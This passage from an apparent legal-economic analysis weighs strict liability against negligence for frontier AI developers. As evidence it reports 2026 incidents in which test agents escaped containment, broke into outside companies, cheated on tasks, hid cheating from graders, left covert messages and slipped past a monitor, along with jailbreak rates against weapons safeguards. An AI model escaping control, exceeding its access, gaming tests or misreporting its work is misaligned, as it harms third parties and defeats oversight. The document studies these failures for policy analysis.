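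Ramakrishnan notes that as such abilities spread to more developers, it will become harder to call their work uncommon. Shavell's criticism is then especially strong. Suppose strict liability would lead one developer to spend $2 million a year on precautions that no court would have required, and these would prevent $10 million of expected harm. The net gain would be $8 million a year. If fifty developers did the same, the net gain would be $400 million a year, but they might escape strict liability because their work was no longer uncommon.

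Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities is difficult because danger is a matter of degree. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and one that can find them only in simple code. To draw a line between them, a court would have to weigh the risk of each capability against the reasons for releasing it. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law makes that judgement more openly. But a court or legislature could draw the line once for a whole category of models, while negligence requires a new judgement about each defendant. Even an imperfect line might be worth having if it stayed accurate for long enough as the models changed.

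The other half of the test is the risk of physical harm that remains despite reasonable care. Weil thinks the evidence supports calling this risk highly significant for frontier AI, but expects disagreement. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered bodily injury and property damage, but not financial loss or stolen data. A pandemic would clearly qualify, and so would a cyberattack that wrecked a power station's turbines. The July 2026 breaches probably would not, because the reported losses were mostly answers to a hacking test.

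### Suppliers and malicious users

A further obstacle is that strict liability depends on who is carrying on the dangerous activity. Courts generally impose it on people who use dangerous things, but not on those who sell them. A firm that blasts is strictly liable for flying rock, but the company that sold it sound dynamite is not. Ramakrishnan cites *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case against a gun manufacturer in which Oregon's Supreme Court required the danger to be "inherent in the activity itself". The Third Restatement's commentary likewise attributes the danger of guns to their improper use rather than their sale.

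Posner drew a similar distinction. Most of the earlier decisions imposing strict liability for hazardous chemicals involved companies that transported or stored them, whereas Cyanamid had only made the chemical and sent it by rail. He doubted that a manufacturer would become an expert on railways in order to choose the safest route.

If a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon, the developer will compare itself to a gun manufacturer, arguing that the terrorist committed the crime and that millions of other people use the same model for harmless questions. The wording of the Third Restatement may also help the developer, because strict liability requires that the risk remain even when "all actors" take reasonable care. If that phrase includes users, a danger that exists only when somebody misuses the model does not count. Weil, however, includes catastrophic misuse among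 the risks that reasonable care may fail to control.

A developer's argument that it merely supplies a tool is strongest when it has published the model's weights, since it has then handed over the dangerous thing much as a gun seller does. When customers use a model over the internet, the developer's computers carry out each request, and the developer can refuse a request or close an account. A court could reasonably say that such a developer is taking part in the activity. However, that distinction would give developers another legal reason to publish the weights.

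The supplier rule protects a developer much less when the model itself causes the harm. If an agent running inside the developer's company escapes and damages another firm's machinery, the developer has not supplied the agent to anyone, and no user has misused it. The developer has kept something dangerous on its own premises and failed to contain it, as Rylands did. The case is harder when a model goes wrong while a customer is using it properly. The danger is inherent in the model, but the customer may be the one carrying on the activity, like a builder whose dynamite throws rock further than anyone expected.

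The existing category therefore fits accidents inside AI companies best and deliberate misuse worst, even though a pandemic started on purpose is among the most serious harms at issue. A legislature could extend strict liability to misuse, but that would depart from how courts treat guns.

### The scholars and the courts

*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson 2024) argues that some uses of AI already qualify under the Second Restatement's six factors. Its main example is a widely used tool that predicts which patients need extra care and that favoured white patients over Black ones. Henson would remove the common usage and location factors for AI, and would add compulsory insurance like the nuclear industry's. He compares AI with nuclear power because the creators of both admitted that they did not fully understand the harm their work could do. But a tool for selecting patients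 is very different from a frontier model that could help cause a pandemic, and careful testing might reveal the tool's bias. The example is better evidence that the six factors are flexible than that frontier AI satisfies them.

Porcaro proposes making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full damages from either. This would avoid some disputes over which of them was at fault. It would cover a developer that runs its own models, though apparently not one that only publishes weights for others to run. The proposal would be hard to reconcile with the common-usage requirement if it applied to every ordinary user.

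Porcaro adds that judges and juries would no longer have to study cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care requires. That is only partly true, because a judge must know what reasonable care can achieve to tell how much risk remains after it. But both courts in the Chicago case treated whether strict liability applies as a question of law for the judge, so once a state's highest court had settled it, later victims would not need to argue it again unless the technology had changed.

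Weil supports strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI but does not expect courts to reach it by applying existing doctrine mechanically, because treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation". When a critic wrote that even Weil thought advanced AI very unlikely to fit the legal definition, Weil objected that this confused what courts will probably do with what they should do. Weil argues that courts should extend the category if the evidence persuades them that these systems pose a significant risk of human extinction, because the category is meant to cover such risks even without a precedent.

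Ramakrishnan, by contrast, cites the supplier rule and the spread of dangerous capabilities to argue that the category fits AI poorly, but accepts that legislatures may change the law. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes strict liability for AI in general, arguing that an AI-enabled treadmill does not pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot and that negligence and products liability have long coped with new technologies. Henderson also argues that no theory of tort law could justify one set of rules for harms caused by AI and another for everything else.

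These are good reasons to reject a rule that covers every AI product, but they have less force against one limited to catastrophic harm from frontier models. Like the rule for blasting, such a rule would depend on how large the risk is and how much of it remains even when people take care. Henderson prefers field-specific legislation for catastrophic risks, and such a law could include strict liability.

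No court appears to have classified AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. In late July 2026, Porcaro thought it was only "a matter of time" before somebody tried the argument in court, but conceded that it might not succeed. One state's courts or legislature could adopt the classification while neighbouring states continued to apply negligence.

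## How much risk remains when AI developers are careful

The argument for strict liability depends on a large risk remaining even when people take reasonable care, and the test for abnormally dangerous activities has a similar requirement. More than a century of accidents supports that assumption for blasting. Frontier AI has a short record and has not yet caused the kind of catastrophe at issue, so the evidence has to come from smaller failures, tests and expert judgement.

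As in Posner's treatment of the tank-car leak, an accident that ordinary care would have prevented is evidence of negligence, while one that happened despite the best known precautions is evidence of residual risk. But one accident can be evidence of both. Suppose a zookeeper carelessly leaves a cage unlocked, and a tiger gets out and mauls a passer-by. Besides the zookeeper's negligence, the accident shows that nobody has taught the tiger not to attack people, so the public's safety depends entirely on locks, which sometimes fail even at careful zoos.

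### The break-ins of 2026

During cybersecurity tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computers of outside organisations. In these tests, a model usually has to attack a practice system. To measure the most the model can do, the developer turns off the safeguards that stop customers from using it for hacking.

In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes from CNN, Meta blames the testing company Irregular for a configuration error that gave the model internet access. Irregular also ran the test in which Google's Gemini got out of its test environment. *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Google's account that the model guessed login details and entered three websites that it treated as part of the test. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026),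 it took no data. Before either test began, someone could have tried to reach an outside website from inside the test environment. That check is cheap and familiar, so a victim would have a good negligence claim against the testing company, and perhaps against a developer that never checked its contractor's work.

Configuration errors also allowed the four break-ins that Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes that none of the four break-ins would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

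Anthropic also faults the models' behaviour once they were online, and some of that behaviour was easier to prevent than the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but treated the attack as authorised because the company had almost the same name as the fictional target. When researchers replayed the episode, the model kept engaging with the company's systems about 69% of the time. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The original instructions did not list which systems the model could attack, so adding a sentence or two might have prevented the break-in. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up on a task it had accidentally made impossible, but another configuration error had disabled the stop command.

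Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real. In replays, stronger evidence hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it now considers one training decision a mistake. It had trained one version of the model with exercises that set an impossible task and rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and another version without them. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation.

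A plaintiff could call this decision a breach. Anthropic could answer that, at the time, it had little evidence that the exercises worked and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of the exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. So the best precaution Anthropic has identified reduces biased reasoning but does not eliminate it.

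The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents looks like better evidence of residual risk, because the test environment had no direct internet connection. OpenAI (2026) explains that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages. No check of the settings would have revealed this flaw. The agents then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

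OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes weeks of warnings. In May, agents began using the package software to leave one another messages, and some found a way onto the internet, which an internal team noticed around the same time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in the same cybersecurity evaluation but advised that the evaluation could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the software, and responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI fixed the problems it had found and resumed testing on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and by July 13 they had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

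The May escape may therefore be part of the residual risk, but a jury could easily find that a careful company would not have restarted the tests in July. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. After the breach, it used its own models to look for other flaws in the package software, and they found some. If it had done this before the tests, it might have closed the agents' way out.

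The agents' persistent cheating is a harder problem. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for exploiting their surroundings, and that both behaviors increased during training runs behind the incident. It fixes such loopholes when it finds them, but at the scale of its training it struggles to ensure that every task has a legitimate solution. Tasks without one seem especially risky. No model has solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI could easily have dropped those 198 tasks, but finding every faulty task in its training data would be much harder.

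The UK government's AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. A configuration check would therefore have made no difference, but a court could still ask whether it was reasonable to connect a model without its usual safeguards.

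Newer models behave better, though not reliably. Anthropic built a simulated hacking test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models acted harmfully only when their reasoning correctly described the setting as a simulation.

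If every developer checked its tests properly, the remaining risk would depend on how often containment failed anyway and what the model did next. Suppose, for illustration, that one test in 10,000 still reached the internet by accident, and that the model did serious damage in a third of those cases. A company that ran 300,000 tests a year would then cause about ten damaging incidents a year, even if it ran every test carefully.

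### Tests of current models

For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security startup Gray Swan ran AI agents based on 20 models through 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks and measured how often they cheated. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gray Swan also tests how often attackers can get past a model's safeguards against helping with biological and chemical weapons. Its results for three models released in November 2026 are as follows.

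| Model | Runs with cheating | Attempts that broke biological safeguards | Attempts that broke chemical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 6.2% | 5.7% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, which suggests that a developer's efforts matter. If an agent that cheats in half its runs injures someone, the plaintiff can cite these models as evidence that the agent's developer could have done better. But the differences reflect more than care, since cheating rates among Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

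Some easy precautions remove most cheating by AI models. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though the warnings made four models cheat more. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks that offered tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes that closed off shortcuts reduced cheating by 87.7% without making the models less successful. A developer that skipped such measures would be negligent under the Hand formula if the cheating caused serious harm.

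Models that rarely cheat in one test may cheat more under other conditions. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Agents also copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. A developer that tested its agents one at a time would not have discovered this, but now that the result is public, a court might expect it to test them in groups.

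The results for biological safeguards are harder to interpret. If attempts were independent, a 2.9% success rate per attempt would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can close the account of someone who keeps trying. An attacker who gets a forbidden answer is also still far from having a weapon. The figures show that current safeguards can fail, but not how likely anyone is to cause a pandemic.

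Cyber safeguards look stronger on released products. Anthropic found that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three break-ins it studied in depth. OpenAI found that running a model with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during the evaluation more than a hundredfold. These findings are good reasons to expect less risk from ordinary customers' use than from tests with the safeguards off.

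Monitoring has surprising gaps, though. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Hiding the reasoning takes almost no effort, but Anthropic learned how much difference it made by studying an accident.

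### From small failures to a catastrophe

If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, the chance that a given run causes a catastrophe is much lower than 0.8%, because almost all cheating is trivial and a disaster would also require a dangerous capability, access to something important and the failure of everyone who might have intervened. In the 2026 break-ins, the agents were trying to finish their tests, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had wider goals or tried to escape oversight. OpenAI's models did try to hide cheating from the automated graders, but there was little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

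In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that an AI system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with important decisions, and that a system that pursued its instructions recklessly would fail those early trials. If so, companies will see many small failures and correct them before a large one happens. The 2026 incidents partly support this view, since developers found the problems, published them and changed their training and monitoring.

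But the agents were inside a company that was still deciding what they could do, and they obtained access to Hugging Face's servers that nobody had entrusted to them. The early trials also did not work as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, because Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic regards the incidents as more serious cases of known problems, and warns that they could do far more harm in more capable systems. The remaining risk will shrink if developers' methods of control improve faster than their models' abilities, and grow otherwise. The figures for cheating have improved at some companies, but they are not enough to tell which will happen.

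The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose developers had released 80 frontier models without a catastrophe, and each release had the same independent chance of causing one. If that chance were 3.7%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophe in 80 releases. At 95% confidence, the record would therefore rule out only a risk of about 4% or more per release, which is far higher than anyone would tolerate. The real record supports even less confidence because newer models are more capable than older ones.

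### Expert estimates

Some specialists think the danger is great. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated that AI has more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Hubinger judged current models low-risk. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high, according to Forbes Australia.

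Other forecasters have given much lower figures. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory for calculating them.

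A plaintiff would have trouble using these numbers in court. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) governs expert evidence in federal courts and has influenced most states. Under it, judges consider whether others can test the expert's method, whether it has a known error rate and whether specialists generally accept it. A personal estimate of the chance of extinction does poorly on all three. The experts here also disagree by a factor of ten or more and cannot show how they reached their figures, though honest disagreement alone would not normally exclude their evidence.

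The estimates also cover the whole industry, including careless companies, thieves and governments, while the risk that matters for liability is the risk that remains when developers are careful. Someone could believe that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and that most of this risk comes from carelessness. Their estimate would then support negligence as well as strict liability. A developer sued over a current model could also quote Hubinger's view that current models are low-risk. Legislators do not have to follow the rules of evidence, so they can give informed opinion more weight, but they too would need to ask how much of the danger would remain if developers were careful.

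### A small chance of an enormous loss

Even a very low probability can make the residual risk large. Suppose that, after taking every precaution its competitors take, a developer releases a model with a one-in-100,000 chance of helping to cause a pandemic that kills ten million people. At $10 million per death, the harm would be $100 trillion. The expected loss is

1/100,000 × $100 trillion = $1 billion.

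The release would have to be worth more than $1 billion plus the cost of care to justify the risk. Yet the developer could make a thousand such releases and still have a 99% chance of never causing a pandemic.

The same arithmetic raises the standard of reasonable care. If a further $300 million of testing would halve the chance of a pandemic, it would prevent $500 million of expected harm and leave $500 million. The Hand formula therefore requires the testing, even if no competitor does it. Reasonable care leaves a large risk in this example only because the developer has no further precautions that are worth their cost. Frontier AI developers could plausibly be in that position, since nobody knows how to remove the behaviour seen in 2026, but this depends on what further spending on safety would achieve.

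The result also depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be only $100,000. To rule out a chance of one in 100,000 by experience alone, developers would need about 300,000 releases without a pandemic. Multiplying an imagined probability by a large enough loss could make even teaching chemistry look intolerable, so the calculation needs independent evidence that the disaster could happen in the way it assumes. The break-ins provide some of that evidence for cyberattacks by AI agents. The safeguard tests provide less for pandemics, because they cover only one of the steps an attacker would have to complete.

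### Whether the harm is foreseeable

Both negligence and strict liability generally require the harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact sequence of events that causes it. A company that stores explosives can foresee an explosion without knowing what will set it off. Frontier developers test their models for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks because they foresee those kinds of harm. In its report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI calls deliberate attacks by groups of AI agents "a credible near-term threat". It would struggle to argue later that such an attack was unforeseeable. But liability also depends on how significant the risk is, and a foreseeable risk may be small.

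Developers also learn from each other's published failures what to guard against. Before May 2026, few companies would have thought to check whether agents in separate tests were leaving one another messages. A developer that fails to check in 2027 will have little excuse, and its victims may be able to prove negligence. Strict liability would matter most for the first victims of each new kind of failure, who are injured before anyone knows which precaution was missing.

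## Benefits to others, misuse, and the case for negligence

Even if a large risk remains when developers are careful, making them pay for the resulting harm could leave society worse off. Developers earn only part of what their models are worth. Many customers would pay more than the price, and people who never use a model may benefit from a drug it helped to discover. Economists call these gains external benefits because the developer earns nothing from them. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes but earns only part of the benefit will do less development than is best for society.

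### Outside harm and outside benefit

In *Duty in Tort Law* (2006), the legal scholar Keith Hylton develops this objection into a general theory of liability. The standard economic view favours strict liability where reasonable care is not enough to prevent accidents. Hylton argues that care never prevents every accident, so this view seems to favour strict liability for everything. It also fails to explain why some courts have applied negligence to zoos, where a substantial risk remains however careful the keepers are.

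Hylton would instead compare the harm an activity does to outsiders with the benefit it gives them. A lion in a back garden, for example, endangers the neighbours and gives them little in return, whereas a zoo offers the public a good deal. If the harm is much larger, strict liability is best because it discourages the activity. If the two are about equal, negligence is best, because a careful actor neither pays for the harm nor earns anything from the benefit, and the two distortions to the actor's incentives cancel out. If the benefit is much larger, courts may do better to impose no duty of care, which encourages the activity by saving the actor the cost of care. In *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008), Hylton makes the choice of rule depend both on these outside benefits and on how far people impose similar risks on one another.

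The zoo is a weaker example when it comes to nonusers, because the draft Restatement would make it strictly liable to its neighbours no matter how much the public enjoys visiting.

### Adding outside benefits to the four releases

In the four-release example, the releases were worth $10 million, $7 million, $3 million and $2 million to the developer, and each cost $1 million in care and left $3 million of expected harm. Now suppose that each release also gives other people a benefit of e million dollars that the developer cannot collect. The developer's choices stay the same, so it makes two releases under strict liability and four under negligence. The social gain, in millions of dollars, is

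9 + 2e under strict liability, and

6 + 4e under negligence.

Negligence does better once e exceeds 1.5. Without benefits to others, the two extra releases together leave society $3 million worse off, so making both is worthwhile if they bring other people more than $3 million.

| External benefit per release (e) | Strict liability | Negligence | Strict liability plus a subsidy of e |
|---|---|---|---|
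| 0 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 12 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 15 | 18 | 18 |

The last column shows the best attainable gain in each row. When e is 2, a subsidy of $2 million per release makes the third release profitable even for a strictly liable developer, and the fourth breaks even. Negligence also reaches 14 in that row, but only because the fourth release is worth exactly what it costs. When e is 1.5, strict liability deters a release that would have added $0.5 million, and negligence allows one that costs society $0.5 million, but the subsidy avoids both mistakes.

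When e is 3, the outside benefit equals the remaining harm, and negligence does as well as any rule could, as Hylton's theory predicts. But negligence starts to do better than strict liability at half that level, so its defenders need not show that the benefits to others are as large as the harm.

They do need to show that the particular releases that strict liability would prevent would greatly benefit others. AI as a whole may be enormously valuable, but the fifth model of its kind may add little, because most of its users would otherwise have used one of the other four. And e can be negative if a developer's profit comes mostly from beating its rivals to market. Ramakrishnan also warns against judging AI as a whole, but does so to defend AI's benefits. Even if fully autonomous agents do more harm than good, models that help diagnose diseases probably do not.

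### Subsidies

Shavell accepts that a strictly liable firm will do too little work if that work benefits others, but would correct this with a subsidy. Suppose each blasting job does $5,000 of expected harm to outsiders and brings them $1,000 in benefits, perhaps because employed people commit fewer crimes. The price of each blasting job should then include an extra $4,000. Strict liability adds $5,000, and a $1,000 subsidy reduces that to the right amount. Negligence adds nothing, which is right only if the benefit equals the harm.

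Weil proposes the same combination for AI, with grants, tax credits and prizes for development that benefits others. Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. In Weil's view, negligence is itself a badly targeted subsidy, because a careful developer in effect receives a subsidy equal to the harm left with victims. If two models do other people the same amount of good, but one leaves $3 million of expected harm and the other leaves $30 million, the second model's developer gets ten times as much help. Victims also bear the burden of this subsidy, whereas taxpayers would fund a grant.

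Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could work out the right subsidies. This would be hard even for cars, and foundation models have far more uses, many of them unpredictable. No such scheme is likely soon, so a court that adopted strict liability now would do so without the subsidy. This is a good reason for judges to hesitate, but a legislature could enact strict liability and the subsidy together.

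The government could instead wait for an accident and pay part of the damages. Ramakrishnan thinks this would amount to a public compensation scheme, and sees little reason to make injured people win a lawsuit before they can claim from it, or to limit it to injuries caused by AI.

### Answers that a model withholds

A subsidy for releasing a model does not reward particular answers. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask want to avoid taking too much, but a few may use the answer to harm themselves.

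Suppose that over a year these answers earn the developer $20,000, give users another $500,000 in benefits and cause $100,000 of expected harm. Society gains $420,000 if the model answers, but a strictly liable developer would lose $80,000, so it would train the model to refuse. A $2 million subsidy for the whole release would not change this, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered. Only a payment for those answers would help, and officials would have to set a separate payment for every useful thing a model can do. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing if a court considered the answers reasonable, so it could let the model give them.

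Liability can also affect which customers a developer serves. Some members of the public who use chatbots have mental health problems, so a strictly liable company might prefer to sell equally profitable services to businesses.

Negligence liability can also make developers overcautious. Ramakrishnan concedes that courts make mistakes and that even a developer that was not negligent has to pay its lawyers. Ramakrishnan proposes that judges dismiss many weak claims early, sometimes by ruling that the developer owed no duty of care. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), which Ramakrishnan cites for the test courts use to decide whether a duty exists, a woman said that her husband had caught Covid at work and passed it on to her. The Supreme Court of California held that his employer had no duty to protect her, partly because of the burden such a duty would place on the wider community.

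A ruling that a developer owes no duty of care can be expensive for society. In the four-release example, the developer would save $1 million per release by taking no care, and the expected harm from each release would rise from $3 million to $8 million. It would make the same four releases as under negligence, but society would be $16 million worse off. A ruling that the developer's conduct was reasonable as a matter of law is safer, because a developer must still take care to benefit from it.

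### A rule limited to catastrophes and nonusers

Most of Ramakrishnan's cases are objections to strict liability for everything AI does. In one, a person misuses dosage advice. In another, a lawyer discusses suicide with a model for research and later uses what it said. In a third, a patient dies after a hospital's chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The first two people are users and the patient has dealings with the hospital, so a rule that protected only nonusers would leave all three cases to negligence and other existing law.

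Ramakrishnan's main evidence that liability can drive useful products from the market comes from vaccines. Ramakrishnan quotes the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who credits a law shielding manufacturers with reviving vaccine research, bringing new vaccines into use and partly stabilising prices. The example shows that companies may stop selling a product even when its benefit to the public far exceeds its harm. But most people with vaccine injuries had taken the vaccine themselves, and the harms were individual injuries, not catastrophes. Congress also set up a fund that compensates the injured without proof of fault, which is closer to Shavell's combination of payment and public support than to ordinary negligence.

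Ramakrishnan's coding tutor example is harder to dismiss. A model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal the contents. The wallet's owner is a nonuser, but the loss is far too small to count as a catastrophe. If the beginner went on to shut down a regional power grid, however, a rule that depended only on the size of the harm would make the developer pay billions of dollars, even though it had done nothing different. The developer's safest response would be to make the model teach everyone less. The same could happen with Ramakrishnan's email tool, which helps a criminal spread malicious software to many more computers. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes therefore excludes most everyday cases but does not completely protect ordinary, useful abilities.

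Limiting the rule also concentrates its effects on fields such as virology and computer security, where the same knowledge can prevent or cause a disaster. Suppose a developer can offer a model's advanced virology help to all its customers, only to laboratories whose identity it has checked, or to nobody. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars a year.

| Who gets access | Developer's earnings after the cost of checks | External benefit | Expected harm | Social gain | Profit under strict liability |
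|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 | −4 |
| Checked laboratories | 1.3 | 9 | 1 | 9.3 | 0.3 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Strict liability leads the developer to the best choice here, serving only the laboratories. Negligence does too if a court would find it careless to serve everyone. Otherwise, the developer earns more by skipping the checks. But if the checks left $2 million of harm instead of $1 million, a strictly liable developer would lose $0.7 million by serving the laboratories, so it would withdraw the service and society would lose $8.3 million a year.

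Developers already use such intermediate options. OpenAI lets people use its models for riskier security work if they verify their identity. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent questions on some dangerous topics to a less capable model. The more easily developers can separate dangerous requests from useful ones, the less society loses by making them pay for misuse.

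### Liability for dangerous capabilities

A legislature could protect the coding tutor by limiting strict liability to harm that results from an abnormally dangerous capability. Designing a new pathogen would qualify, but teaching programming or sending emails would not. Ramakrishnan objects that danger is a matter of degree, but even if so, the legislature could still list a few reasonably clear cases.

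Even a clear list would leave a problem of causation. An AI agent might attack a water company by writing a convincing email to an employee, finding a flaw in the control software and working out how to exploit it. Writing the email is an ordinary ability, but working out the exploit may be on the list. A court would have to decide whether the listed ability caused the damage, and the developer would argue that the email was the main cause.

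If lawmakers leave a dangerous capability off the list, its victims can still sue in negligence, whereas including a widely useful one may lead developers to withhold it from everyone. This favours a short list that begins with abilities few people need, such as designing pathogens that spread more easily. Victims of harm from anything else would have to prove breach, so negligence would remain the rule for most harm that AI causes.

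### Tools that help defenders

Ramakrishnan's objection still applies when a capability clearly belongs on the list. A model that can attack computer networks can also find the flaws that their owners need to fix. Suppose that publishing such a model would earn its developer $20 million, help criminals do $50 million of damage and prevent $200 million of damage from other attacks. Society would gain a net $170 million. But under strict liability, the criminals' victims could sue the developer for $50 million, while the companies that escaped attack would owe it nothing. The developer would lose $30 million by publishing the model, so it would keep the model to itself. A court applying negligence could count the attacks prevented and find that publishing the model was reasonable.

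Ramakrishnan acknowledges that it is an open question whether real models help defenders more than attackers. In 2024 the US government's cybersecurity agency reported a general consensus among security experts that publishing security tools helps defenders more than it harms them, partly because attackers often get such tools anyway. That consensus was about conventional software tools, and a model that carries out attacks by itself may be different. Ramakrishnan expects the case for publishing to grow stronger as powerful models spread.

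Subsidies are more practical here than for dosage advice because there is only one benefit to estimate, and governments already pay for network security. If the government paid the developer $40 million to supply the model, the developer could cover the $50 million in damages and keep $10 million. The developer could also give the model to defenders first, so that they can fix flaws before criminals can use it to look for them. In 2026, Anthropic released a powerful model to organisations that included operators of critical infrastructure before offering it more widely.

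Hylton's comparison may favour negligence for a model that finds software flaws and strict liability for one that designs pathogens. A software company can release a fix within days, but a vaccine takes months to develop, make and distribute, so defenders gain less from knowing about a new pathogen.

### When a developer should pay for someone else's crime

Some writers think only the person who misuses a model should be liable. Solowey (2024), in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, criticises a bill that would make AI providers liable for their users' financial offences and would weaken or remove the need to prove the provider's state of mind. Solowey calls this "the lazy way out" and argues that it conflicts with economics and long-standing legal principles. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng would go further and limit liability to specific applications, so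 that developers of the underlying models would have none. Ramakrishnan considers that position indefensible.

The criminal can prevent the crime most easily, by not committing it. If courts could find every criminal and make them pay in full, there would be little need to involve the developer. But someone who starts a pandemic may be impossible to identify, and no individual could pay for the harm. The threat of a lawsuit will also do little to deter someone willing to risk life in prison. So it makes sense to ask who else could have prevented the harm, and at what cost.

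American courts have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check that buyers have a driving licence, even though they could. The Restatement (Third) gives this as an example of courts protecting ordinary commerce from claims over what customers do later. Like the dealer, the coding tutor is useful to nearly everyone it serves. Its developer also cannot tell the future thief from the other pupils, so making the developer pay would reduce teaching and add very little safety.

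A developer whose model can help make a biological weapon has better ways to prevent misuse. It can check who its customers are, refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious patterns and look for new safeguards. Few customers have a legitimate need for the capability, so restricting it does less harm. The developer should be liable for another person's crime where it can reduce the danger without withdrawing something that many people need. Negligence already covers a developer that ignores a cheap safeguard, but strict liability would also give developers a reason to withhold the capability when no safeguard works.

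### When someone else changes the model

Careless users, like criminals, can make a model dangerous after its developer has finished with it. In another of Ramakrishnan's cases, a developer gives a university a copy of a model's weights. The university carelessly trains the model further to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. The university chose the medical data and could have tested the finished system, so it could have prevented the mistake more easily than the developer. Ramakrishnan would hold the developer liable only if it had some reason to expect carelessness.

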